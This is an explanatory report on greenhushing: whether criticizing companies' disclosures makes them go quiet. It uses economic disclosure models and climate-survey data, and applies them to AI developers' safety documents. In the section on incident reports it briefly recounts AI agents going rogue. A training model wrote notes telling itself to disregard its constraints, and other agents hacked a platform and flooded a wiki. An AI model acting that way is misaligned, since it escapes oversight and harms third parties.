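# Greenhushing and whether criticizing disclosers deters AI safety disclosure

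## What greenhushing is, and what AI developers publish about safety

Greenhushing means deliberately saying little or nothing about real environmental work or targets. Companies often do it to avoid attack, and some people now fear that AI developers will go quiet about safety for the same reason.

The fear arises because a company that publishes more about safety gives critics more to criticize. Suppose two companies build advanced AI models. One publishes a long document on the dangers of its newest model, and the document has flaws, such as a test that measures the wrong thing or an account of a safeguard that is too vague to check. The other publishes nothing. A critic can criticize the first company's document in detail, but can do little about the second company beyond complaining that there is nothing to read. So the more open company gets the bad press, and executives at both companies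 may conclude that they should publish less.

Criticizing companies for what they disclose may or may not lead them to disclose less. This is a factual question, and people who study corporate climate claims have been arguing about it for longer than people who study AI.

### Greenhushing, greenwashing and giving up

Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2016), in *Greenhushing*, call greenhushing the converse of greenwashing, which means making an organization look greener than it is. They sort firms by how well they treat the environment and how much they talk about it. Firms that perform well but keep quiet are greenhushing, while those that perform well and talk about it are "vocal green" firms. Firms that perform badly are greenwashing if they talk a lot and "silent brown" if they keep quiet.

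To an outsider, the two kinds of quiet company look the same, and so does a company that has dropped its environmental work. That company's press releases also stop, but because it has nothing left to report. When a company greenhushes, the public loses only information, because the work continues. But in Earth Hero's *Greenhushing is the New Greenwashing*, Xavier Font, the 2016 paper's lead author, warns that companies unable to speak freely about acting sustainably may be tempted to stop doing it.

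Nobody seems sure who coined "greenhushing". TechTarget's *What is greenhushing?* puts the earliest reported use in 2008. In Trellis' *Greenhushing*, Joel Makower, a writer on sustainable business, recalls an older, related term, "greenmuting", which was the subject of a chapter in Makower's 2008 book. Makower says "greenhushing" became more common after a consultancy's survey found that many executives planned to keep quiet about their climate targets.

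The study by Font and colleagues, published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, brought greenhushing into academic research. To show that a firm is hushing, a researcher needs an independent record of what the firm does. Font and colleagues used audits from a certification scheme in England's Peak District National Park, comparing those of 31 small hotels, guesthouses and holiday cottages with the same businesses' websites. Of 1,389 statements in the audits, 407 (about 30%) appeared on the websites. Only one website mentioned climate change.

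Eight interviews with owners and managers suggested why. Owners did not want to lecture people on holiday or make them feel guilty. Some thought guests saw a trade-off between sustainability and quality, believing, for instance, that environmentally friendly cleaning products clean less thoroughly. Fear of looking hypocritical to cynical customers is part of the study's explanation, but campaigners and journalists are hardly mentioned in it. The study that started research on greenhushing therefore gives only weak support to the idea that critics cause it.

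Later definitions often take that idea for granted. MIT Sloan's *What is greenhushing?* defines the practice as downplaying goals "to avoid public comment and uninformed scrutiny". This is a poor starting point for finding out whether scrutiny is the cause, because the definition already assumes that it is. Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022), in *Why companies might under-communicate their efforts for sustainable development*, separate the behavior from its motives, which they sort into four groups. Some firms don't realize that their work is worth mentioning, some do it for its own sake and see no need to advertise it, and some worry that customers will think a green product is inferior. Only the fourth group, avoiding scrutiny and charges of hypocrisy, involves critics.

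### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish several kinds of safety document at different times, none of which is an exact equivalent of a sustainability report. Critics can use each kind differently.

A *scaling policy*, which some developers call a frontier safety framework, is a developer's published, standing set of rules for handling severe risks as its models grow more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on a table of capabilities that would call for stronger precautions, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training serious help in making chemical or biological weapons. For each capability, Anthropic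 lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It declines to commit to carrying out the industry column alone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Readers can use a scaling policy to compare how a developer handles a severe risk with what it said beforehand it intended to do.

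A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the form to the "model card", a short document that researchers proposed in 2019 to accompany a trained model. Google DeepMind still uses that name for documents that serve much the same purpose as system cards. The developer controls the text, but outsiders supply some of the evidence. For example, more than fifty experts took part in adversarial testing and safety assessment for OpenAI's GPT-4. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that its cards include the findings of outside assessors "where possible and relevant".

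The evidence in a system card varies in strength, and much good criticism consists of distinguishing the stronger evidence from the weaker. A benchmark score supports a claim about performance on that benchmark. When testers trick a model into misbehaving, they prove that a weakness exists but don't show how common it is. A statement that an internal board reviewed the release shows only that the board met. Samadi warns that smooth prose can combine all of this into what sounds like a finding of safety.

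Developers publish system cards when they release products. A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of how much risk its models pose at a given time, whether or not it has just released one. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report is to cover all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues check it for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. In February 2026, two weeks before it adopted this schedule, Anthropic published a forerunner, a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

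In a risk report, a developer explains which disasters it considered, how far its safeguards reduce the chance of each, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic allows itself to redact parts of the public version, but promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. It requires itself to bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. It must also arrange an outside review, which may stay private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. A developer could therefore gradually disclose less while still publishing every report on time.

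An *incident report* is a developer's account of a case in which its system did something harmful or unintended. OpenAI published six in September 2026 under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one case, a model in training left notes on 27 occasions telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. An outsider would have had almost no way of discovering this. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to make public, and the reports can come late. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, including two it had flagged as "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The law also requires some incident reporting, but under the European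 Union's code the reports go to authorities and not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### Who the critics are

"Criticism" covers very different kinds of pressure. Safety researchers and commentators read companies' safety documents closely and argue about whether the evidence supports the conclusions, or whether a company has kept its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for example, the commentator Zvi charges that the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy broke promises that many people had relied on. Journalists report the most striking passages to a much larger audience. Campaign groups can quote a company's admissions when they argue for regulation, rivals' sales staff can mention them to customers, and users can switch to another company.

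Politicians and public officials have powers that other critics lack. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, fifteen American states demanded that the evidence be kept, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. If a company goes quiet after both a scathing blog post and a letter from an attorney general, the blog post is probably not the reason.

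### The deterrence claim in four parts

In this report, a *discloser* is a company that publishes information it could have kept private. The deterrence claim is that criticizing disclosers causes them, or others watching, to disclose less. Makower's blunt version of the reasoning, published in Trellis, is that a company that says nothing gives people nothing to criticize, let alone sue over. In MIT Sloan's account, Jason Jay, who directs the school's sustainability initiative, describes a more gradual process: claims raise expectations, which bring scrutiny, which can turn into a hunt for "gotcha" moments.

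That is plausible. But it rests on four separate propositions, and each of them could be false while the others are true.

1. *Disclosers receive more criticism than silent firms.* There are hints of this. In the online discussion *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, one participant picks apart a claim that OpenAI repeats about its training methods, then admits to paying "far too little attention" to Google's Gemini or to Chinese models. One person's reading habits prove little, though, and fame may explain them as well as openness does. Silence can also draw fire of its own. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then had to acknowledge that it had not told the public.

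2. *Criticism, and not something else, makes them say less.* The Peak District owners kept quiet mainly for the sake of their guests. AI developers have reasons of their own. The grounds that Anthropic gives for redacting a risk report are legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, and while the list is explicitly incomplete, fear of critics is not on it. A company would hardly write that reason down, of course, so its absence settles nothing. It does mean that a thinner document published after a wave of criticism is not yet evidence that the criticism thinned it.

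3. *What they withhold was worth having.* If a company cuts boilerplate or unfounded reassurance, readers lose nothing and may even gain. The Peak District results point to a worse possibility. Font and colleagues found that easy, vague claims, such as caring for the countryside, took up a larger share of the websites than of the audits. Checkable facts, such as the measured efficiency of solar panels, tended to stay in the audits. If AI developers trim in the same way, the test results will go first and the statements of commitment will stay.

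4. *The same holds for AI developers.* A guesthouse that greenhushes is hiding something good about itself. An AI developer that stops publishing incident reports is hiding something bad, and its readers may need that information to protect themselves. The developer also has different customers and far fewer competitors, and the law obliges it to publish some of what a hotel could leave out. These differences could make silence either more tempting or more costly, so evidence from climate reporting can suggest what to look for in AI but cannot stand in for AI's own record.

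## Working out when criticism makes silence pay

A company that publishes nothing gives critics little to quote, but readers can still draw conclusions from its silence. If they conclude the worst, the company gains nothing by keeping quiet. Economists have modeled this problem since around 1980, mostly with salespeople and company managers in mind. Their models help work out when criticism would lead a firm to stay silent.

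### Why readers should suspect a silent firm

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. A seller with three apples could truthfully say "at least three", so buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has none. Similarly, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by saying seven. Since buyers assume the worst case that each statement allows, the seller might as well give the exact number.

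Economists call this the *unraveling result*. The best firms publish first, to set themselves apart. That lowers readers' opinion of the firms still keeping quiet, so the next best publish too, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesperson who can withhold data but can't falsify it. The salesperson's best response to what Milgrom calls the buyer's "extreme skepticism" is to disclose everything. The buyer's suspicion is enough to bring this about, without a law requiring disclosure or anyone punishing silence.

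The result depends on strong assumptions: publishing is free, readers can check what they read, and they know whether the seller is holding anything back. Milgrom concedes that the buyer in the model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman gives an example of information that buyers can't easily check. A doctor could explain their ulcer research to a patient only by first giving the patient years of medical training. The doctor could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but the patient couldn't verify it. Some of the evidence in a system card is also hard to check without expert training.

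### Costs and ignorance

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that when publishing has a cost, a firm publishes only if its news is good enough to cover it. Smith works through a simple version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford course lecture. If c is the cost and T is the quality of a firm only just willing to publish, then T − c equals the average quality of the firms below T. Readers can no longer assume the worst of a silent firm, since it may be a middling one for which publishing wasn't worth the cost.

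In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richarson (2001) summarizes Verrecchia's work and explains that a higher disclosure cost raises the threshold for disclosure. More precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does a firm more damage. In these models, which don't include critics, the cost might be the expense of preparing and verifying a report or the help it gives competitors.

Silence can also benefit a firm when publishing carries no penalty. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One answer, in Smith's account, is that some managers have no information and can't prove it. Readers then can't tell a silent firm with bad results from one with no results, so firms with bad results can stay silent. A firm that knows it is better than average still publishes,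 but the more likely readers think it is that a firm has no information, the more firms can withhold theirs. This seems relevant to AI because outsiders can be confident that a large developer tests its models, but they often can't tell whether it ran a particular test.

### Adding critics to the model

Critics can enter such a model as costs. Let q be a firm's quality, which readers learn if it publishes. The *disclosure penalty*, k, is what the firm loses through reactions to something it published, over and above being valued at its true quality. The *silence penalty*, s, is what it loses because it published nothing, beyond what readers infer about its quality. The firm then compares two payoffs:

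- Publishing: q − k
- Staying silent: (average quality of silent firms) − s

Suppose a third of firms have quality 0.9, a third 0.4 and a third 0.3, there are no penalties, and at first nobody publishes. Readers value every firm at the average, about 0.53, so the 0.9 firms publish. The average among the silent firms then falls to 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 firms could get by publishing, so they publish too. Readers can now infer that any silent firm has quality 0.3, so it makes no difference to the 0.3 firms whether they publish.

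If critics now impose a penalty of 0.2 on any firm that publishes, the 0.9 firms still publish, because they keep 0.7. A 0.4 firm would keep only 0.2 by publishing, but gets 0.35 by staying silent alongside the 0.3 firms, so two thirds of the firms go quiet. At a penalty of 0.7, even the 0.9 firms would keep only 0.2 by publishing, so no firm publishes.

| Disclosure penalty (k) | Silence penalty (s) | Who publishes | Payoff to 0.9 firms | Payoff to 0.4 firms | Payoff to 0.3 firms |
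|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Everyone | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0 | Only the 0.9 firms | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Nobody | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Everyone | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

In the last row, critics are as hard on silent firms as on those that publish, and every firm publishes again. A firm publishes when its quality exceeds the average of the silent firms by more than k − s, the gap between the two penalties. Mild criticism of disclosers alone therefore silences most of these firms, but even much harsher criticism silences none of them if it falls on all firms equally. To tell whether critics are driving a company into silence, one has to look at how they treat its silent competitors as well as how harshly they criticize its documents.

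For some penalty sizes, the outcome also depends on what readers expect. Suppose k is 0.5 and s is zero. If readers expect the best firms to publish, they value a silent firm at 0.35, and a 0.9 firm does better by publishing, which leaves it with 0.4. If they expect nobody to publish, they value a silent firm at 0.53, and the same firm stays silent. Both outcomes are stable. Smith proves that when a costly-disclosure model has two outcomes like this, no firm does worse in the quieter one. An industry that has become silent may therefore stay silent even if critics are no harsher than before, although readers would be better informed if the best firms published.

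The example can also include Dye's ignorant firms. If both penalties are zero but half of the firms have never tested themselves, and readers can't tell which, silence is worth 0.46 because so many untested firms of average quality are silent. The 0.4 and 0.3 firms with results therefore hide them even without criticism. If only a tenth of the firms are untested, silence is worth about 0.36 and only the 0.3 firms hide their results.

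The deterrence claim also covers companies that see a competitor criticized. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties that each try to influence the same reader. Under some conditions, one party's disclosure makes the others more inclined to disclose when concealing information is costly, and less inclined when disclosing is costly. If this carries over to criticism, the effect on other companies depends on whether silence or disclosure draws the larger penalty, as well as on the size of the gap. If silence draws the larger penalty, one company's openness would tend to make others more open.

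### When activists punish half-truths

The worked example assumes that every publisher faces the same penalty, but real activists criticize some companies more than others. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for best greenwash because its "Beyond Petroleum" advertising played up renewable energy and left out its efforts to find more oil. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) report in *Greenwash* that Exxon, which had spent years publicly doubting climate change, attracted less attention from activists. They built what they believe was the first economic model of greenwashing to study how firms respond when activists punish half-truths.

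In their model, a firm has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The public knows the chance of success, r, which amounts to the firm's reputation. With probability θ, the manager learns how each activity turned out, and can then publish or withhold a result but can't lie about it. If the firm publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. If the activist finds that the firm hid a failure, it punishes the firm, perhaps through a boycott or an advertising campaign. The activist doesn't punish a firm for failure itself or for complete silence.

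This penalty can change a firm's behavior only if its manager knows of one success and one failure. A firm with only good news publishes it and a firm with only bad news hides it, no matter how harsh the activist is. Without a penalty, a firm with one success and one failure publishes only the success. Once the expected penalty is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure, the firm no longer gains by publishing only the success, so it publishes both results or neither.

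Whether a firm publishes its results depends on its reputation. If everyone expects it to fail, it publishes both successes and failures, because it gains a lot by showing a success and loses little by admitting a failure. If everyone expects it to succeed, the reverse is true, so it publishes neither. The dividing line is at a reputation of r = 1/(2 − θ), so the choice also depends on the manager's knowledge, θ.

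Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of success at each of two activities, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If one succeeds and the other fails, publishing both results is worth 1. When the manager learns each result only half the time, silence pays if the chance of success is above 0.67, so this firm stays silent. Readers value its silence at about 1.27 because they think the manager may not know the results. When the manager learns each result 90% of the time, the dividing line rises to 0.91. Readers then find silence suspicious and value it at only about 0.57, so the firm publishes both results.

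Lyon and Maxwell call the firms that go silent "uninformed greens" and those that open up "informed browns". The same campaign can therefore increase disclosure at one company and reduce it at another. When the expected penalty is smaller, some firms with middling reputations keep publishing only their good news. Lyon and Maxwell advise activists who want more disclosure to choose their targets carefully, and they consider firms with poor prospects better targets.

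This differs from the worked example, where the best firms are the last to go quiet, because readers start out knowing different things. In the example, they can't tell firms apart until the firms publish, so the best firms have the most to gain from publishing. Lyon and Maxwell's well-regarded firm has less to gain because it already had its reputation before publishing. If their model applies to AI, a developer with a reputation for safety and incomplete knowledge of its own systems would be the most likely to go quiet when criticized.

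The model also implies that a firm has no incentive to measure its own impact better, because ignorance is a good excuse for silence. Lyon and Maxwell cite research that found many American firms declined to adopt an environmental management standard because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. They see this as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems, which would make ignorance a less believable excuse.

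Their evidence supports the "opening up" half of the model better than the "going quiet" half. They cite a study of the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors press companies to reveal their emissions. It found that shareholder resolutions increased disclosure more in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than in others. Their evidence for the going-quiet half is mainly interviews in which managers worried about looking self-serving. Later researchers have tested more directly whether firms keep quiet to avoid looking hypocritical.

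### What critics punish, and what firms publish instead

Lyon and Maxwell's activist punishes true but one-sided statements. Other critics punish false claims or honest bad news, and these penalties have different effects. Suppose that critics in the worked example penalize only firms that overstate their quality. An honest publisher then faces no penalty, and everyone publishes. This holds only if the critics are accurate. If they wrongly accuse one honest publisher in three, with a penalty of 0.6 each time, the expected penalty for honest publication is 0.2, and the 0.4 and 0.3 firms stay silent.

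A penalty on bad news deters disclosure even when critics have their facts right. Suppose critics take 0.2 from any firm that reveals a quality below 0.5. The 0.9 firms publish without penalty and the others stay silent, so critics never impose the penalty. An observer would see little harsh criticism and might conclude that critics were deterring nobody.

Companies can easily confuse this penalty with the drop in standing that comes from readers learning the truth about them. If a 0.3 firm publishes and its standing falls from 0.53 to 0.3, an executive may see the fall as punishment for being transparent, but critics couldn't prevent it without misleading people about the firm.

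So far the firms have had only two options, but a real company can also publish something vaguer. This gains nothing in Grossman's market, because buyers take "at least six" to mean six. It can help when there are penalties to avoid. When k and s were both 0.7, every firm published specifics. With the same penalties, if critics can attack only specific, checkable statements and they count any document as disclosure, a vague document escapes both. All the firms then publish one, so readers can't tell them apart and value each at the average of 0.53. Even a 0.9 firm would be worse off giving specifics. A silence penalty therefore works only if critics apply it to missing information, not just to missing documents.

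The Peak District websites' vague claims about caring for the countryside look something like this. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes a related tactic in which some firms, under pressure to report their environmental impacts, publish relatively harmless ones and so appear open.

Selective reporting is easier when readers have limited attention. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a certain number of facts, and the salesperson offers the most favorable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns what they are. Still, someone who publishes a long or difficult document isn't necessarily hiding something. *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a more recent model of financial reporting, implies that markets may react better to complex releases than to simple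 ones, contrary to the usual belief that firms make bad news complicated.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single audience. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022), in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*, observe that researchers have neglected the question of whom firms disclose to, although a firm can inform a small group privately. Falchi and colleagues note that a greenhushing company may likewise be silent toward customers but open with its employees or environmental watchdogs. An AI developer that removes a test result from its system card could still be sharing it with a regulator. The public would then lose the information, but the people with the power to act on it might still have it.

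In the standard models, managers care only about how outsiders value the firm today. Real managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, as Smith acknowledges. They may want a reputation for candor, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. A company with a long future might therefore keep disclosing despite a good deal of criticism.

Quality is also fixed in advance, so criticism can't make anyone's work better or worse. Lyon and Maxwell explicitly leave a firm's choice of environmental projects to later research. The assumption matters most in the last row of the table, where everyone publishes but the 0.4 and 0.3 firms end up below zero whatever they do. A real firm in that position might improve its work to escape the criticism, or drop the work altogether.

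Perhaps the most important omission is that criticism can make people want more information. A critic who complains that a system card omits a certain test tells readers that the test exists. Next time they may look for it in that developer's card and its competitors' cards, and think less of any company that doesn't supply it. In the model's terms, attacking a discloser can raise the silence penalty along with the disclosure penalty. When k is 0.2 and s is zero, only the 0.9 firms publish. If criticism raises both to 0.3, everyone publishes, even though the disclosure penalty has risen.

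Something like this may have happened after March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that major oil companies, on average, then doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon had to explain itself to shareholders, but its competitors wrote more too, though they could have stayed quiet. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny, which made half-truths riskier across the industry. Investors and the public wanting to know which company might be next would explain the doubling just as well. The doubling is only in space, though, so it doesn't show whether the companies admitted to any failures.

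## Did companies really go quiet about climate targets?

Much of the news coverage of greenhushing goes back to two surveys by South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy. In both, many companies said they were keeping quiet about their climate targets or communicating less than before. But journalists, and sometimes South Pole itself, overstated the results. Researchers who count what companies publish found that most large companies kept their targets and kept reporting, though with much less publicity.

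### The first South Pole survey

A company with a *net-zero target* promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions close to zero by a certain date and to remove from the air as much as it still emits. A *science-based target* commits a company to cutting emissions as fast as climate science requires. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks such targets and publishes a list of the ones it approves online.

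In August 2022, a market research firm surveyed 1,220 organizations for South Pole across 12 countries and regions. Nearly all had more than 1,000 employees, and the respondents were in charge of sustainability. In South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), 72% of the organizations said they had set or committed to a science-based target, and 23% said they had set one but did not plan to publicize it. Based on that 23%, an article in The Japan Times (2022) called greenhushing "pervasive". A South Pole director later told Grist, an environmental news site, "We definitely brought it into the mainstream."

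South Pole's report gives the 23% as a share of all respondents, which would mean that nearly a third of the companies with science-based targets planned to keep quiet about them. Its press release, *Going green, then going dark* (2022), gives it as a share of only the companies with such targets.

In a note to editors, South Pole distinguished listing a target with SBTi from publicizing it widely. A company that didn't promote its target could therefore count as greenhushing even if the target was on a public website, where any critic could find it.

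Other companies may have had no real target to keep quiet about. South Pole relied on companies' own reports of whether they had targets, and 82% of the oil and gas companies claimed to have science-based ones, even though SBTi was refusing most companies in that industry. South Pole suggested that some of them might not know what setting such a target involves.

### How a quarter became 70%

South Pole covered 1,400 companies in its next survey, in 2023, and its staff published the results in January 2024. The most widely repeated figure was that 70% of companies were greenhushing, but other accounts of the same survey put the share at about a quarter.

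The lower figure combines answers to two questions in *Destination Zero* (Kähkönen, Hagbrink and colleagues, 2024). Of the companies sampled, 44% said communicating their climate goals had become harder, and 58% of those said they were communicating less as a result. That is about 26% of the whole sample, or roughly 360 companies.

The higher figure, 70%, is the share of publicly listed companies in the sample that admitted to greenhushing, according to Kähkönen and colleagues. Grist then reported that 70% of "sustainability-minded companies around the world" were deliberately hiding their climate goals. Grist left out the restriction to listed companies and treated communicating less as hiding.

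Even for listed companies, 70% is probably too high. About 900 companies in the sample were listed, and 70% of them would be about 630, but only 360 companies in the entire sample said they were communicating less because it had become harder. The 70% most likely describes only the listed companies that found communicating harder. Kähkönen and colleagues are similarly loose elsewhere, introducing 86% as the share going quiet among consumer goods companies that found communication difficult, then repeating it as if it described the whole sector.

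In its press release, South Pole (2024) applied the 58% to a larger group, the companies that found communicating at least as hard as before. If this group also includes the 24% who found it about as hard as expected, roughly 39% of the sample were going quiet. That is many companies, but less than the majority that South Pole's interim chief executive claimed in the report's foreword.

The "about a quarter" figure may also come from a different mix-up. The NewClimate Institute, a climate research organization, writes that South Pole found companies "going green, then going dark" in about a quarter of more than 1,400 cases. That slogan comes from the 2022 survey, so NewClimate seems to have combined that survey's result with the second survey's sample size.

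South Pole's surveys give little sign that greenhushing was growing, although South Pole called it "the new normal". The share of companies that did not plan to publicize their science-based targets fell from 23% in the first survey to 18% in the second. The two surveys covered slightly different countries, so the fall may not mean much. In the United States, 60% of companies said they were communicating more about climate action.

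South Pole acknowledges that neither sample represents companies in general. In the second survey, 83% of companies had net-zero targets, compared with 8% of the 77,000 companies in South Pole's database. Of the surveyed companies with targets, 37% planned to reach net zero by 2024 or earlier. South Pole's staff doubted that this was possible, so some companies that went quiet may have been hiding unrealistic targets rather than good work.

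South Pole also stands to gain commercially if companies feel freer to make climate claims. It advises companies on reaching net zero and develops projects that generate carbon credits, which companies buy to make up for their emissions. This interest doesn't make the survey answers false, and South Pole published enough detail for readers to see the problems with its headline figures.

For its third report on the subject, which covered only finance, South Pole (2025) surveyed sustainability executives at 350 banks, insurers, asset managers and pension funds. It found that 27% of the firms were making more conservative claims about their net-zero strategies or green credentials. A firm might do this to hide real achievements, or because it has stopped exaggerating. Margot Seeley of ABN AMRO Investment Solutions, whom South Pole quoted alongside the results, took the figure as a sign of falling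 ambition and also observed that financial institutions were communicating more about their climate strategies.

### NewClimate's objection

NewClimate doubts that there is a greenhushing trend. It reviewed more than 70 corporate climate strategies from 2022 onward and found no sign that companies had retreated from transparent, well-supported communication. It did find companies withdrawing carbon neutrality claims. These claims relied on *offsetting*, in which a company pays for emission cuts elsewhere to cancel out its own emissions on paper.

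Danone, for example, stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral. Around the same time, it published more specific pledges, including one to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030. Volvo Group dropped similar claims about some of its factories and gave more detail on how it would cut emissions across its value chain, for instance by buying low-carbon steel. NewClimate considers both changes an improvement. Austin Whitman, who ran a nonprofit that certifies climate pledges, told Grist that companies that had misled the public "should shut up about it."

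South Pole and NewClimate could both be right, because they were looking for different things. A company that had dropped its carbon-neutrality claims could truthfully tell South Pole that it was communicating less, while NewClimate would see better disclosure in the same company's new strategy.

NewClimate points out that nobody independently checked the answers companies gave to South Pole. But NewClimate read published strategies, so it couldn't detect work that a company never mentioned without something like the Peak District audits. Its sample was also small, as it admits, and made up of major companies. NewClimate isn't neutral either. It grades companies' climate claims and argues for stricter rules, so it has a reason to doubt that scrutiny makes companies go quiet.

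A more recent survey gives some support to the idea that companies do good work without mentioning it. GlobeScan and BSR's *State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026) surveyed 124 senior sustainability professionals at large companies, and over 60% said their employers took more action than they communicated. But this is probably true of most organizations in most years, and it was true of the Peak District hotels long before anyone was talking about a trend. More of the surveyed companies had recently raised their sustainability goals (19%) than lowered them (13%).

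### What companies published

Companies can go quiet in several ways, and some matter more than others. If a company issues no press release for its sustainability report, critics can still find the report. If it stops publishing emissions data, critics can no longer check its progress. If it drops a target, it is no longer committed to meeting it, and it may also be abandoning the work.

Researchers have counted all of these. Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026) summarizes the latest count by Teneo, an advisory firm that tracks how American companies release their sustainability reports. Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026*, examined the reports of about 540 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Serafeim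 and Lu (2026) studied the annual reports that public companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The most useful source on targets is a yearly count covering nearly 2,000 large listed companies worldwide. NewClimate Institute's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) gives the 2025 figure, and EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) gives the 2026 figure. NewClimate produces the count with several partners, so the count isn't independent of the objection to South Pole.

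| Share of companies with | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press release for their sustainability report (US) | 62% (2025) | 32% (2026) | Teneo, in Sustainability Online |
| Direct emissions data in a sustainability report (US) | 83% (2024) | 74% (2025) | Delmas and colleagues |
| A net-zero target (worldwide) | 63% (2025) | 64% (2026) | NewClimate Institute; EHS Today |
| Work on climate solutions in mandatory filings (US, climate-relevant industries) | 45% (2022) | 49.6% (2023) | Serafeim and Lu |

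Publicity fell most, but Teneo found that 87% of the companies that published a sustainability report in 2025 had published another by its 2026 count. Some of the other 13% may just have been late, since many companies published later in the year than before. The average report was still 69 pages long. The drop in press releases seems to have started before 2026, because GreenMoney's *US businesses double down on sustainability reporting* describes an earlier fall of 26% over two years. Someone who followed these companies through the news might think they had gone silent, even though most of their reports were still available.

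Disclosure of emissions data fell less, but the loss is more serious. Delmas and colleagues found that the share of companies publishing a sustainability report fell 6.8 percentage points in 2025, the first decline in their four years of tracking. This probably explains much of the fall in emissions disclosure, because the researchers took their data from those reports. They warn that companies may also be cutting material from the reports they still publish, which would not show up in a count of reports.

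A gap in climate reporting doesn't always mean that a company is retreating from disclosure. Ingka Group, IKEA's largest franchisee, left out most of its value-chain emissions while its main supplier overhauled its emissions systems. Ingka explained the omission and said it was temporary.

Reporting by large American companies grew until 2024 and fell in 2025, well after "greenhushing" had become a familiar word. This timing doesn't fit the claim that companies began to go quiet in 2022. The earlier growth is consistent with what American companies told South Pole in 2023. However, South Pole found the most greenhushing in France and Sweden, and counts of American reports can't test that finding. The mandatory filings show that American companies were reporting more climate work in the year South Pole ran its second survey, but they don't settle what happened after 2023.

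More companies set climate targets during the same period. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2022* (2022) counted 702 large listed companies with net-zero targets in June 2022, up from 417 in December 2020. By September 2025 there were about 1,250. Growth then stalled, but few companies dropped their targets. Even in the United States, the share with one fell only from 52% to 51% in 2026. Smaller companies have been setting targets too, and in January 2026 the number of companies with science-based targets approved by SBTi passed 10,000 (SBTi, 2026).

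The number of climate targets can hold steady while the targets themselves get weaker. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) includes a first analysis of how some of the world's largest companies are quietly changing their targets. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that some leading banks have gone further and withdrawn climate commitments altogether. A bank that has dropped its commitment is not greenhushing, because it no longer has a commitment to keep quiet about.

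Companies can also keep a target but disclose too little for readers to judge it. Delmas and colleagues found that the number of S&P 500 companies with net-zero targets had risen from 118 to 248 since 2021. But 91% of the companies in the index did not disclose a transition plan, and in 2025 fewer published the emissions data needed to check their progress.

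## Separating criticism from other causes of corporate silence

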